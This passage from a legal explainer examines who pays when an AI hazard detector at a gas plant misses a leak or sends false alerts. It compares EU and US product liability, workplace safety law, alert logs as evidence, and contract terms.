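The developer can often cap by contract what it owes the plant, but not what it owes the technician. Product liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to avoid misses than to avoid false alarms. That is broadly the right priority for a hazard detector, but false alarms can also lead to injuries if staff start to ignore alerts. A court might consider that when deciding whether a detector with constant false alarms was defective, though such a defect would be harder to prove than a plain miss.

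To recover damages for the lost production, the plant has to show that the developer broke a term of the contract. One false alert breaches a promise of no false alerts, but probably not a promise that 99.9% of decisions will be correct.

### How far member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 EU countries less than four months before the deadline and found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany then passed its law on 8 October. Austria had completed a consultation on a ministry draft, but as of 4 December its government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky.

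Claimants normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that has not yet passed a law implementing the directive, the technician would have to ask the courts to interpret existing rules in line with it as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed a looser test for when proof is too difficult, and Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

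### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, to help people who claim that someone was at fault. The technician might have used it against the detector's installer. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit, and presume that a proven fault had caused the harm. National law would still have defined fault.

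The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It officially withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Parliament's internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued that countries would have applied the law in different ways.

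Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and a "Wild West approach". Cristina Frattone argues in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because the product directive leaves out many kinds of harm and national fault rules vary. But she also criticises the proposal for its vague thresholds and for not defining fault.

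The proposal suited hazard alerts poorly because its preamble suggested that it did not cover damage "caused by a human assessment" when AI had only supplied information or a recommendation. If an operator had dismissed a true alert because the system labelled it low risk, the developer could have argued that the operator's judgement caused the harm. Frattone thinks courts might have avoided this result where the AI had substantially influenced the person's decision. Even so, companies would have had a legal reason to have a person decide whether to shut down after an alert, whether or not this made anyone safer.

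*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible. Bertolini considered the original proposal worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). Strict liability for a single operator would make claims simpler for victims, but the law would need to settle whether that operator was the developer or the plant.

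The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when Socialist and Green MEPs called for new AI liability rules and the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act can require a detector to be accurate and a company to oversee it, but it does not provide compensation for the technician's medical bills.

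### The same accident in the United States

If the plant were in the United States, the technician would usually receive workers' compensation, which covers medical care and part of lost wages without proof of fault. In return, the technician generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. Texas is an exception because private employers there can opt out, which exposes them to negligence claims.

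Most states also allow a lawsuit when the employer intended the injury, but they define intent differently. Ohio generally requires a deliberate intent to injure, but presumes it when the employer deliberately removed a safety guard. In New Jersey, it is also enough that the employer knew an injury was substantially certain. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery Co.* (2002), a worker lost parts of his fingers in a machine whose guard the employer had tied up for years, lowering it only for safety inspections. Workers had reported close calls before the accident. The state's supreme court let the case go to a jury. An employer that turned off a detector, ignored reports of leaks and hid this from inspectors might face a similar claim, but ordinary carelessness about alerts would not be enough.

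The technician can sue the developer, usually for a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The technician could point to a lower alert threshold, an extra sensor or training images with steam. The developer would reply that a lower threshold would have produced too many false alarms, so the case might depend on the trade-off between misses and false alarms that engineers make when they set the threshold.

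American courts have not settled whether software alone is a product. A detector sold as a device is clearly a product, but a model supplied online may not be. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling in one case. A missed gas leak should be easier to treat as a product defect because it has little to do with free expression.

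American procedure gives the technician better access to evidence held by the plant, because a party can subpoena records from a company it is not suing. But in some states a jury can assign part of the fault to the employer even though the technician cannot sue it, which can reduce what the technician recovers. If damages are $2 million and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the employer, the developer might owe only $800,000. Under the EU directive, the employer's share would not reduce the developer's liability to the technician.

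The false alert leads to much the same result as in Europe. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court barred product claims under maritime law for purely commercial losses when a product damages only itself. Most states have a similar rule, so the plant would have to rely on a warranty or another contract term. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, companies can usually exclude liability for lost production unless the exclusion is unconscionable.

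### Bills on AI product liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also make companies that use an AI system liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify it. A technician suing under the Act would not have to argue that a cloud-based model is a product.

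Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI in their work, provided the developers publish information about the model. A control-room operator probably would not count as such a professional, but the bill, like the human-assessment exception in the withdrawn EU proposal, gives more of the responsibility to the person who uses the AI.

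Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

### Unanswered alerts as evidence of knowledge

The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. In a 2003 letter of interpretation, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) said it must prove that workers were exposed to a hazard, that the hazard was recognised and likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible way to correct it existed. OSHA normally uses the clause only if no specific standard applies. A plant with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas in one place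 usually falls instead under the process safety standard, which covers the maintenance of sensors and alarms.

The clause does not entitle the technician to damages, but an OSHA investigation can uncover evidence that is useful in a civil case.

A company's own records can prove that it recognised a hazard. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, the company contested a workplace safety citation, arguing that its training and safety procedures had made the work safe. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld the citation, relying partly on SeaWorld's own reports of earlier incidents.

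An alert log could be used in the same way. Suppose the log shows 12 alerts about the compressor in the three weeks before the fire, all sent to a supervisor who opened none of them. That record would suggest that the company had been told about a leak and did nothing.

How much the log proves depends on how often the alerts were right. The example monitor in the first section would give about 30 false alarms in three weeks, so 12 unanswered alerts from it might prove very little. They would be much stronger evidence if a technician with a handheld detector had confirmed gas after two of them. It would also count against the employer if checking an alert took two minutes and nobody ever checked one. An employer that records the result of each check can show that it had good reason to distrust a particular alert, or that it responded promptly.

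Failing to keep logs is risky for manufacturers in the EU, where a court may presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging the law requires. In US federal courts, a company that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit can face sanctions. The court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit may therefore go unpunished, but it destroys evidence that a careful employer would need.

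### Does human review shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can be blamed for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

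The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 partly supports her argument, because it shows that blame can fall unevenly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the driver had been looking at a phone, and accident investigators criticised both the driver and the company.

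The argument applies less well to compensation. The technician will usually sue a company with money or insurance, and after Marshall the company paid the penalties. A reviewer is more likely to be disciplined or dismissed or, in rare cases, prosecuted. But a company can still use the reviewer's mistake to dispute its responsibility, for example by arguing that its detector worked and the operator failed to act.

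Supporters of named responsibility reply that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, provides some evidence for this. Students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Naming a person also avoids the confusion over roles that occurred at Marshall.

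But accountability can only improve what the person controls. The threat of blame will not give an overloaded operator more time to check alerts. A plant could hold the operator responsible for following the written alarm procedure, and a manager with a budget responsible for the detector's misses, false alarms and staffing. If it holds only the operator responsible, Elish's criticism seems right.

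### What a contract can settle

The contract is the plant's main protection against the cost of false alerts, so it should specify more than a general accuracy figure. For example, it could limit false shutdowns to two a year and set a fixed payment for each additional one. Both sides can count shutdowns, and a fixed payment avoids a dispute over the value of lost production. A low cap on liability can make such promises nearly worthless. If the contract caps the developer's liability at an annual fee of €40,000, the plant bears at least €260,000 of its loss.

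A promised detection rate is much harder to enforce from operating experience. With four leaks a year, a detector that catches 95% of leaks will miss at least one in about 19% of years, while one that catches only 80% will miss none in 41% of years. The contract should therefore require a test before the plant relies on the detector. Catching all of 59 varied, independent test leaks would support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The test should include steam, and the developer should repeat at least part of it after each major update.

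The contract can also require the developer to keep the model version, threshold, scores and sensor data for each alert, along with data from periods without alerts. Without the data from those periods, nobody could later establish what the model did during a leak it missed. The plant needs a right to all these records even if the developer goes out of business or the contract ends.

Companies can agree who will ultimately pay for an injury. In the US, an employer may agree to reimburse the developer for a worker's claim, although states limit such agreements. The employer can then end up paying indirectly for an accident over which the worker could not sue it. In the EU, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company for a defect.

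None of these terms can reduce the technician's rights under the EU directive, which bars contracts from excluding or limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A promised detection rate can also count against the plant. A plant that agreed to a 5% miss rate knew before the accident that about one leak in twenty would produce no alert, and a court or regulator could ask what else it had done to protect the technician.
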